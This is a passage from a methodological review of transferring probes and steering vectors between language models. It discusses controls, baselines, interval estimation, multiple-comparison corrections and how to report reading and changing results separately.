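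Even at a cosine of 0.97, the part of the prediction at right angles to the true activation is 23% of the prediction's length. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which raises the cosine between any two of them, so the 0.97 should be compared with the cosine from a mismatched-pair map.

The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for native ones. Correcting the length recovered only two questions, and Zhang and Xin conclude that length contributed little to the failure. But this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of direction. If the directions were bad enough to break the model, correcting the length could not help much, even if vectors of length 0.85 would also have broken it by themselves. Replacing the target's activations with the same activations shrunk to length 0.85 would test the effect of length alone.

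Another cause may be that Zhang and Xin replaced activations along the whole sequence, including the first token's. In models of this kind, the first token's activation can be extremely large and hardly depend on the text, and a separate study discussed below found that replacing it disrupted attention for the rest of the response. Repeating the experiment without replacing that activation would be a simple check.

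The weak addition tested very little because its strength was only 0.01. The push was about 0.01% of the native length if the vectors kept their own length, and 1% if the researchers rescaled them first, so either way it was close to another sham. The gain from 0.088 to 0.093 amounts to fewer than two questions, and its 95% interval includes zero. Strengths between 0.01 and 0.30 would have been more informative.

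### When no positive control works

Zhang and Xin's experiment could show that replacement does harm, but it was unlikely to show that transfer helps. The target answered fewer than 9% of the questions, and text from the source model didn't raise that score. The source model was also smaller and was given the same passage, so its text may have added nothing useful.

The measure is also weak. Zhang and Xin checked 65 responses that contained the correct answer as a string of letters but did not match it exactly. In 31, the letters were only part of something else, which their whole-word rule is meant to exclude. In another 29, the answer appeared but not as the response to the question. Only five were correct but wordy, and all five came from the condition in which the target read the source's text. The untouched score of 0.088 may therefore consist largely of accidental mentions, and the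 text may have helped in a way the score missed.

An easier task would have fixed part of this problem. An even better task would use a fact available to the source but not to the target. If the target answers correctly when it receives that fact as text, the task has a working positive control, and a failure with translated activations would then be informative.

Zhang and Xin also pool the three versions of each condition as 1,188 results, although they come from the same 396 questions. Full replacement and replacement with zeros both lowered the score by 8.59 percentage points, but the interval is 3.20 points wide for the three pooled runs and 5.56 points wide for the single run with zeros. The ratio is 1.74, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$, the factor by which an interval would shrink with three times as many independent questions.

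*GYROval* (2026) quotes Miller's warning, from an earlier paper on error bars, that several answers to one question are not independent draws. *evalci* (2026), a software library, handles this by resampling whole questions along with all their answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit. For weak addition in Zhang and Xin's case, the correction would only widen an interval that already includes zero, and the damage from replacement is too large for the correction to matter.

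### What the shuffled condition can show

Giving the target another question's translated activations was as destructive as giving it the right ones. The matched activations scored 0.008 at native length and 0.003 without the correction, and the shuffled ones scored 0.006, differences of one or two questions. Zhang and Xin take this as evidence that the activations carry something specific to each question. The result doesn't support that, because if the activations carried usable information about the question, the matched ones should have done better than the shuffled ones.

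The result also does not show that the activations contain no such information, because both conditions broke the model so badly that it could hardly have used any.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separate two comparisons that make this clear. Write $A_M$ for accuracy with the matched message, $A_D$ for accuracy with another question's message, and $A_R$ for accuracy with none. The overall gain and the gain from correct pairing are

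$$G = A_M - A_R, \qquad P = A_M - A_D$$

They applied this to existing systems in which one language model passes internal states to another. One system raised accuracy on a set of science questions by 15.4 points, but only 0.4 of those points depended on receiving the right message. Almost all of the gain came from training the connection, which improved the receiving model, rather than from the sending model.

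Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) report a case where the control does separate the conditions in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. They trained small networks to connect models that write by repeatedly revising a whole answer, and gave each model facts the other lacked.

| Test | No message | Matched | Mismatched | $G$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazzaev and colleagues, lookup puzzles | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | +64.3 | +63.6 |
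| Gazzaev and colleagues, science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | +8.2 | +34.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, their own method | 37.5% | 78.0% | 36.4% | +40.6 | +41.6 |
| Zhang and Xin, replacement at native length | 8.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% | −8.1 | +0.2 |

The science questions show why both comparisons are necessary. The matched message beat the mismatched one by 34 points but beat no message by only 8.2 points, so most of the 34-point gap exists because mismatched messages mislead the model.

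Gazzaev and colleagues also replaced the sender's fact with a different one and checked whether the answer followed. In the lookup puzzles, the receiving model changed its answer in 89% of cases and gave the answer matching the new fact in 73%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which any damaging message could cause. A steering vector can be tested the same way, by swapping in the vector for a different behaviour and checking that the new behaviour appears.

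### From similar activations to a change in behaviour

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, by Cárdenas Piepereit, reports three successively harder tests on four models. The first compared the similarity of trained models with that of untrained copies. Because of memory limits, only one pair, Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, received the full comparison.

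| Measure, middle layers | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The untrained networks were far more alike than the trained ones by the first two measures. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large entries in the trained activations, which dominate both measures but hardly affect a ranking of neighbours. The explanation is plausible, but he chose neighbour overlap as the main measure after seeing the problem.

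The second test used the small neural network and the 20 held-out questions described earlier. The third test put the translated activation into the target model's middle layer, at the last token of the prompt "Answer:", and let the target write 25 tokens. The test then averaged the target's activations over that text and checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the one the source model had read. The control runs used the translated activation of a different question.

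| Source → target | Finding the right activation | Same, untrained map | Steering the text to the right question | Same, wrong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 5% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 15% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Success at one test was a poor guide to success at the next. For FLAN-T5, neighbour overlap was three to six times the untrained level, but the map found the right activation no more often than chance, which is 5% throughout. For Mistral, the map found the right activation in nine or ten of 20 cases, but putting it into the model did not move the text towards the question.

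The one positive result is fragile. The 23.3% is 7 successes in 30 trials, but the trials are 10 questions with 3 random seeds each. With seven successes for the real activation and none for the control, the test for paired results gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = 0.0156$$

and the correction for testing three pairs of models raises this to 0.047. Treating each question as one unit replaces the 7 in the exponent with the number of different questions that succeeded, which could be as low as three. With seven questions, the corrected value is still 0.047. With six it is 0.094, and with three it is 0.75. The result therefore stays below 0.05 only if all seven successes came from different questions. Even if the seeds were entirely independent, seven successes spread at random over the 30 trials would do that only about 13% of the time. The trial records are public, so anyone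 can count them.

The control would also be more informative if he counted how often its text landed near the question whose activation he put in, rather than near the original question. If the activations carry content, that rate should also be around 23%.

Even the successful texts rarely answered the question. At most, the activation conveyed a general subject. An activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and an activation for a question about the wheels of a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals.

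The two failures with Mistral lack a positive control. If Mistral's own activation for a question, inserted at the same place, did not steer its text either, then one activation after "Answer:" is not enough to steer this model, and the failures are not evidence against the map. The setup was delicate in pilot runs, where replacing the first token's activation disrupted attention, and generation collapsed into repeated symbols until he added a repetition penalty.

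### Same answer, same computation, wrong operation

A change in behaviour may still come from the wrong part of the activation, because moving an activation from one prompt to another transfers the topic, the format and the likely answer along with the computation of interest. Quirke tested this within single models, but the same controls apply when the activation comes from another model.

In Qwen2.5 7B, Quirke found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing it and four other heads made the answers worse. Quirke could read the prompt type from the selected heads. Restoring the main head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's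 answer rose by 1.21, which looks like a transfer of addition.

The *same-computation control* uses an activation from a prompt that asks for the same operation as the target prompt but differs in other ways. It raised the log-probability by 1.34, so the head had carried over general context from the source prompt, with no sign that it carried addition in particular. A *same-answer control* uses an activation from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer, to check whether the intervention merely makes a familiar answer more likely. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer of the computation, though other components may still carry it.

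Shan found a more positive result, also within one model, Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were to find the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. For each number $x$, Shan subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous" and added the difference to the activation for a different letter's "next" prompt. For the letter i, the answer should then move from j towards h. The score is this movement as a share of the change produced by changing the prompt itself, so 0 means no movement and 1 means the full change.

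| Vector added | Share of the full change |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operation | 0.55 |
| Difference for a wrong operation | 0.29 |
| Random, same length (32 draws) | 0.03 |
| Four shams | 0 |

Nearly all of the effect looks specific when compared with random vectors, but only about half does when compared with the wrong-operation control. That control made a different switch among the study's three operations (next, previous and mirror image, which pairs the first item with the last) and produced an effect of 0.29. It may include part of the effect being tested, because every such switch involves "next" or "previous". The remaining 0.27 is clearly above zero (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34), but it was more than twice as large from numbers to letters as from letters to numbers.

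Shan had specified 36 combinations of tasks and prompt wording in advance. Five passed in the first round and three in a separate confirmation round, but only this combination passed both. A later run with different intervention software gave identical confirmation results. This makes a coding error less likely, but the run used the same model and inputs, so it adds no evidence that the effect would appear in other models or on other inputs.

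## Reporting reading and changing as separate results

Averaging the transfer results for a probe and a steering vector into one score hides how well each tool transferred. Suppose the probe keeps 89% of the native probe's performance and the vector keeps 44% of the native vector's effect. The average is about 67%, the same as if both tools had kept 67%. Someone who only wants to detect false statements should much prefer the first case, because they need only the probe.

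The two results also support different claims. *Statistical agreement* means that the transferred tool predicts or reconstructs what it should in the target model. *Causal agreement* means that intervening with the transferred tool changes the target's behaviour in the same way as intervening with the native tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes, within a single model, the information its activations contain from the information its later computations use. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers usually have to remove or change it and see what effect that has.

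### Directions that read and directions that change

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that reading and changing activations gave different results in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

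In language models, the mismatch between the features a probe reads and the features that change the answer is often a matter of degree. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligns with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On held-out statements, with somewhat larger sets of features, the rates were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe did affect the answer, but less than the shared ones.

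A probe may also rely on directions that add little to its accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions with a strong effect on later layers. The restriction lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% on Llama to 118% on Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker studied the same trade-off with a family of directions. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within each class, the family is

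$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the direction tilts away from anything that varies a lot among texts of the same class, which helps a probe. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is $\Delta$, the usual steering vector. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the best probes had $\lambda$ near $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class. Their AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, while using $\Delta$ as the probe gave 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

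For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as $\Delta$. For sentiment, it steered 76% to 100% as strongly, but the probe used whole reviews while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the range fell to 22% to 54%. So even a native probe can be a poor steering vector. A study that transfers one direction and tests it for both reading and steering may therefore record a steering failure that the transfer did not cause.

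### Twelve transfers, each under its own rule

Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred a probe by the probe rule and $\Delta$ by the steering rule. They tested two concepts on all six ordered pairs of three models, for 12 cases, and fitted the maps on neutral text. They compared each steering vector with the target model's own vector at the same side effect, a KL divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) on neutral sentences.

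For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false answer. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The table gives each retained share, and the lower reference is chance for probes and the unsteered model for steering.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
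|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% on the AUROC scale, and the steering vectors kept 44% to 93%. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. However, the native probes were close to the AUROC ceiling. On the $d'$ scale, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79%, and steering kept less than probing in nine cases. Steering kept less for truthfulness in all six pairs on both scales, but for sentiment in only three pairs on the $d'$ scale.

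For probes, using the wrong rule reduced performance most when Gemma was the target. Probes transferred to Gemma with the steering rule had −10% to 17% of the native probe's performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the probe rule. Probes transferred to Llama or Qwen with the steering rule had 62% to 87%. The steering rule transferred steering vectors better than the probe rule in all 12 cases. Gemma's vectors had 62% to 81% of the native effect on Llama or Qwen with the steering rule, but only −13% to 7% with the probe rule. A study that used one rule for both tools could easily have mistaken the effect of the rule for a difference between the models.

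A Procrustes map, for which the two rules are the same, transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in ten cases. It did worse when transferring sentiment probes to Gemma, keeping 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the Procrustes map, so we don't know whether using a rotation would have narrowed the gap between probing and steering.

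### Steering well while pointing elsewhere

In ten cases, the transferred steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.81 with the native one, higher than vectors built from shuffled labels usually reached. In the other two cases, which transferred sentiment from Llama and from Qwen to Gemma, the cosine similarities were −0.17 and −0.02, but the transferred vectors still had 72% and 70% of the native vector's effect.

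A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a behaviour responds only to the first of three coordinates, and take the unit vectors

$$\text{native} = (0.60,\; 0.80,\; 0), \qquad \text{transferred} = (0.42,\; -0.315,\; 0.851)$$

The transferred and native vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. But the transferred vector's first coordinate is 70% of the native vector's, so at equal strength it has 70% of the effect.

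Gemma's native vector for sentiment probably resembles the one in this example. Its AUROC is only 0.63, which suggests that most of its length has little to do with sentiment. At moderate values of $\lambda$, which remove much of this irrelevant part, the cosine between the transferred and native directions reached 0.50 for transfer from Llama and 0.64 for transfer from Qwen.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for whole representations. Very similar representations nearly always worked equally well for a task, but dissimilar ones often did too, because a task needs only the information relevant to it. Researchers should therefore report the cosine with the native vector but not use it to judge whether a transfer succeeded. When the cosine is negative, they should also test the reversed vector. If it produces the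 same change in behaviour, the original vector's direction is probably not responsible.

### How much of the steering loss comes from the map?

The maps predicted activations less well on texts about truthfulness or sentiment ($R^2$ of 0.13 to 0.47) than on neutral text (0.48 to 0.70). The steering vectors may therefore have lost strength because the maps were inaccurate for activations related to these concepts, even if the models represent the concepts similarly.

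Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this explanation in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They transferred a refusal direction between 11 models and measured how often it made the target model refuse harmless requests. With maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the native effect. This rose to 102% when they added 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts to the fitting texts.

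A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts may supply the refusal direction by itself. Sending random source directions through that map would have tested this, but Armstrong and colleagues sent them only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. They also found that the target's own direction, built from just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, had 97% of the full native effect. The rise from 54% to 102% therefore shows that the fitting texts matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the final effect came from the source model.

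Their *coverage score* at least shows in advance when a map is likely to fail. Let $\delta$ be the source direction, and let the columns of $X$ be the centred source activations on the fitting texts. The score is

$$c = \frac{\lVert (X X^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1} X X^{\top} \delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

where $\lambda$ is the map's ridge penalty. It is near 1 if the fitting texts vary strongly along the direction and near 0 if they hardly do. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 had 99% of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 had 4%. The score needs no labels from the target. But texts about the concept raise the coverage score and make a leak more likely at the same time, so a high score should come with results for random source directions.

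### Two ratios on different scales

The probe ratio compares AUROCs, and the steering ratio compares changes in log-likelihood or log-odds. A ratio of 80% on one scale isn't necessarily as good as 80% on the other, so the difference between the two columns in a row is only a rough guide. A steering effect of 80% can also leave every answer unchanged if the original margins were large.

Chance is also a fair baseline for the probes, but the unsteered model is a weak baseline for steering. Sadeghi and Becker report no results for random directions when steering truthfulness or sentiment, but they do for a further experiment that steered models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. The figures below are percentage-point increases in "I don't know" answers to questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

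| Source → target | Native | Transferred | Random | Share above no steering | Share above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 30.1 | 12.0 | 9 | 40% | 14% |
| Llama → Gemma | 18.3 | 10.4 | 1 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen → Llama | 44.4 | 13.2 | 7 | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 18.3 | 7.3 | 1 | 40% | 36% |
| Gemma → Llama | 44.4 | 14.4 | 7 | 32% | 20% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 30.1 | 23.9 | 9 | 79% | 71% |

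In the transfer from Llama to Qwen, the random direction had three quarters of the effect of the transferred vector. The transferred probes for the same concept kept 89% to 96% of native performance, so the gap between reading and changing is wider here than the usual steering ratio implies. If random directions also affect the truthfulness margin, the steering shares for truthfulness are too high.

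The choice of lower reference can be just as important for reading. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a direction that picks the correct answer to science questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, it kept 16% of the native direction's improvement over the model's ordinary answer scores. Random directions did far worse than those ordinary scores, at about −150% on the same scale. With random directions as the lower reference, the retained share would be roughly

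$$\frac{16 - (-150)}{100 - (-150)} \approx 66\%$$

The 16% indicates whether the tool is useful, while the 66% is closer to a measure of how much of the native direction's information survived. A report should state which of these its ratio is meant to measure.

### What to decide before the test

Sadeghi and Becker preset the thresholds at 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. They called a pair "probe-shared" if sharing was strong under probing but weak under steering, and "both-shared" if it was strong under both. One case was probe-shared, two were both-shared and nine were inconclusive.

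In all nine, the steering share fell between 50% and 80%. A share of 65% would therefore have been inconclusive however precise the measurement. A separate category for partial sharing would be better, with "inconclusive" kept for results too noisy to classify.

The rules also allowed a verdict of "neither shared", but only if the map's $R^2$ on the concept texts was at least 0.8 times its $R^2$ on neutral text. The best map reached 0.47 on the concept texts and 0.70 on neutral text, a ratio of 0.67, so no case could have received this verdict. Researchers can catch such problems by running their decision rules on invented scores before the experiment. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, by Pinto, includes a similar check of its registered rules, which found outcomes that none of the code could produce.

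The layer needs to be chosen separately for reading the model and for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker chose layer 21 in Gemma beforehand and later tested others. Between layers 18 and 27, the truthfulness probe's AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, but the native steering effect rose from 0.37 to 0.56 nats at layer 21, then fell to 0.05 at layer 27. At layer 27, almost any transferred effect would have looked large relative to the native one.

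The prompts matter for the same reason. When the test left out an instruction to answer literally and only when certain, Gemma's native effect dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

Changing the steering strength can reverse a conclusion. Pinto compared the effects of steering vectors when the same models worked in chat and as agents. In one Llama model, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. In all five cases that allowed the calculation, the vector looked weaker in agents at one strength and stronger at another. A researcher comparing a native and a transferred vector should therefore compare them either at a fixed level of side effect or over a fixed, full range of strengths, and publish the whole curve.

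Exclusion rules should depend only on the native tool, so nobody can drop a target because the transfer failed. Armstrong and colleagues required a target to refuse at least half of harmful requests without steering, which excluded Mistral 7B. They also required the native direction to raise refusals of harmless requests by at least 30 percentage points.

They added another rule after the main run, when removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction made all its responses repetitive. Such a rule is reasonable but can still favour one result, so they report the scores with and without this model. With the larger fitting set, the retained share for removal was 82% without Gemma 2 27B and 75% with it.

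A result that misses a threshold set in advance should be reported as a failure, even if the miss is small. Sadeghi and Becker required an intermediate direction to beat $\Delta$ by 10% at steering. For truthfulness, the best one beat it by 9.6%, and they reported a failure. Pinto likewise lists several registered predictions as refuted.

### Intervals, and pairs that share a model

A verdict should depend on the interval as well as the point estimate. Sadeghi and Becker classified their cases by point estimates, as planned. They published intervals for every pair in the "I don't know" experiment, and four of the six cross either 50% or 80%. For example, the steering share from Llama to Qwen was 40%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 56%, so it may or may not be below the 50% threshold. Only the two transfers into Llama are clearly below 50%.

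For TruthfulQA, Sadeghi and Becker computed an interval by resampling whole questions with all their answers. An interval computed this way accounts for the choice of test questions but not for the choice of texts used to fit the tool or the map. Armstrong and colleagues repeated their main experiments with five sets of these fitting texts. When they added candidate answers for only ten questions from each data set, the average share for ARC ranged from 14% to 65% across the five runs.

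Generalising to other models is a further problem because the ordered pairs share models. In the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker, each of the three models is the source or target in four of the six pairs, and so in eight of the 12 cases. If the 12 cases were independent and equally likely to favour either role, at least 11 would favour probing only 0.3% of the time. With the same even odds, three independent models would all favour probing 12.5% of the time. The comparison shows a consistent pattern in three models, but no analysis of the same data can make it strong evidence about other models.

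*The Score Is Not the Structure*, by Rahbar, shows how shuffling the wrong unit can mislead. The study's 272 ordered pairs come from only 17 languages. Steering with another language's direction seemed to help less when the languages were further apart, with a p-value of 0.0006 when Rahbar shuffled the pairs. When he instead shuffled the languages, keeping each language's pairs together, the p-value was 0.155.

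With more models, researchers can apply the same idea to intervals. Armstrong and colleagues draw models at random with replacement and weight each pair by how often its source and its target come up. If Llama comes up twice and Gemma three times, the pair counts six times. These are their results for maps fitted on ordinary questions:

| Retained share | Average | Interval, resampling pairs | Interval, resampling models |
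|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal steering | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| Correct answers, ARC | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77% | 73% to 80% | 69% to 85% |

The interval for ARC excludes zero only when the analysis wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

This method needs a fair number of models. With three, there are 27 equally likely draws. Three of those draws contain the same model three times, so they have no pairs, and another 18 contain only two different models. A study of three models should instead show every pair and make no claim about the average over models in general.

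### Correcting for many comparisons

Twelve cases with two roles each give 24 chances to find something by luck. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{m - k + 1}$$

stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the findings. It looks for the largest $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

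If five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, Holm's method counts only the two smallest as significant, because 0.020 exceeds its limit of 0.0167. Benjamini-Hochberg counts four, because 0.030 is below its limit of 0.040. Holm's method suits a claim that a tool works on a particular model, since a user may rely on that one result. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening many concepts before a second test.

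Sadeghi and Becker used Holm's method to correct 18 comparisons of ways to read a text, but did not correct their other results. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction when they compared how similarly 14 models represent problems of different difficulty.

Reporting reading and changing separately does not correct for a baseline that is too low. Usama and Chang tested whether a probe for correct answers transfers between models. It was right 66% of the time, well above the 55% for shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the probe's subspace changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe beat a constant guess by only about 3 points, so it had found little information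 for the models to use.

If an author claims that a tool both reads and changes a concept in one chosen pair, both tests must succeed, so they need no correction for multiple comparisons. A correction such as Holm's method is needed when an author searches many pairs or concepts and reports whichever succeeded. Holm's method also assumes that every p-value uses the right unit, so it would not have fixed the analysis of the 272 language pairs.

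### A complete report for one pair

The transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma was the only probe-shared case, and its published results fit into a short report. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the retained shares and the native scores.

| | Reading | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Source model and layer | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 of 32 | Same |
| Target model and layer | Gemma 3 12B, layer 21 of 48 | Same |
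| Measure | AUROC on 2,938 held-out answers | Change in answer margin on 409 held-out questions |
| Map | Gemma to Llama | Llama to Gemma |
| Map's $R^2$, neutral text | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Map's $R^2$, truthfulness texts | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Side effect | Does not apply | 0.0020 nats for both vectors |
| Native tool | 0.968 | 0.56 nats |
| Transferred tool | About 0.92 | About 0.25 nats |
| Retained share | 89% (about 75% in $d'$) | 44% |
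| Share with the wrong rule | 10% | 30% |
| Share with a Procrustes map | 89% | **Not run** |
| Random directions in Gemma | **Not reported** | **Not reported** |
| Random source directions through the map | **Not reported** | **Not reported** |
| Mismatched-pair map | **Not reported** | **Not reported** |
| A second truthfulness data set | **Not run** | **Not run** |
| Preset verdict | Strong sharing | Weak sharing |

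The probe kept more of its performance than steering did, even though it depends on the map from Gemma to Llama, which has a lower $R^2$ than the map used for steering. A low overall $R^2$ therefore can't by itself explain the steering loss, although the steering map could still be worse along the direction that steering needs.

The result for reading is fairly strong. The fitting texts were neutral, the native probe provides an upper reference, and the 10% result under the wrong rule shows that not every transferred vector separates true answers from false ones. The main gap is that the labels and the test questions come from the same data set.

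The result for changing is less certain. The 44% is close to the threshold of 50%, and Sadeghi and Becker plot an interval for it but don't tabulate it. More importantly, nobody knows how far a random direction with the same side effect would move the margin. The retained share would be about 42% if that shift were 0.02 nats, but only about 13% if it were 0.20 nats, in which case most of the transferred vector's effect would be non-specific. Running at least 20 random directions in Gemma would settle this without fitting another map.

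A fair summary would be: "A truthfulness probe from Llama 3.1 8B predicts TruthfulQA labels in Gemma 3 12B with 89% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. The transferred steering vector moves the answer margin 44% as far as the native vector does when their side effects are equal. We have not tested whether the steering effect is specific."

### What each outcome permits an author to write

In the table below, X is a concept, Y is a behaviour and B is the target model. In every row except the last, the native tools work on B. If a steering interval lies entirely between the thresholds for weak and strong sharing, the author can use the "reads and changes" sentence but should call the change partial.

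A "reads only" result doesn't mean that B doesn't use the concept. Gemma's own truthfulness vector clearly moved the answer margin, so the transferred vector's weaker effect is due to that vector and the map used to transfer it. A non-specific effect, as in Syed's transfers, can occur whether or not the probe works, so a report of one needs to give the reading result alongside it.

| Outcome | Evidence | Sentence |
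|---|---|---|
| Reads and changes | Both tools beat their controls, and both intervals are above the threshold for strong sharing | "The transferred probe reads X in B and the transferred vector changes Y, with r% and s% of native performance." |
| Reads only | The probe passes, and the whole steering interval is below the threshold for weak sharing | "The transferred probe reads X in B. With this map, the transferred vector has only s% of the native effect on Y." |
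| Changes only | The vector passes and beats its controls, and the whole probe interval is below the threshold for weak sharing | "The transferred vector changes Y in B more than matched controls do. The transferred probe reads X poorly." |
| Neither | Both intervals are below the threshold for weak sharing, and the map predicts texts about X well | "With a map that fits texts about X, neither tool kept more than r% of native performance." |
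| Non-specific effect | The vector changes Y, but controls with the same side effect change it about as much | "The transferred vector changes Y in B, but random vectors with the same side effect do so about as much." |
| Inconclusive | An interval crosses a threshold, a native tool fails, or a necessary control is missing | "We could not determine whether the tool reads X (or changes Y) in B, because …" |
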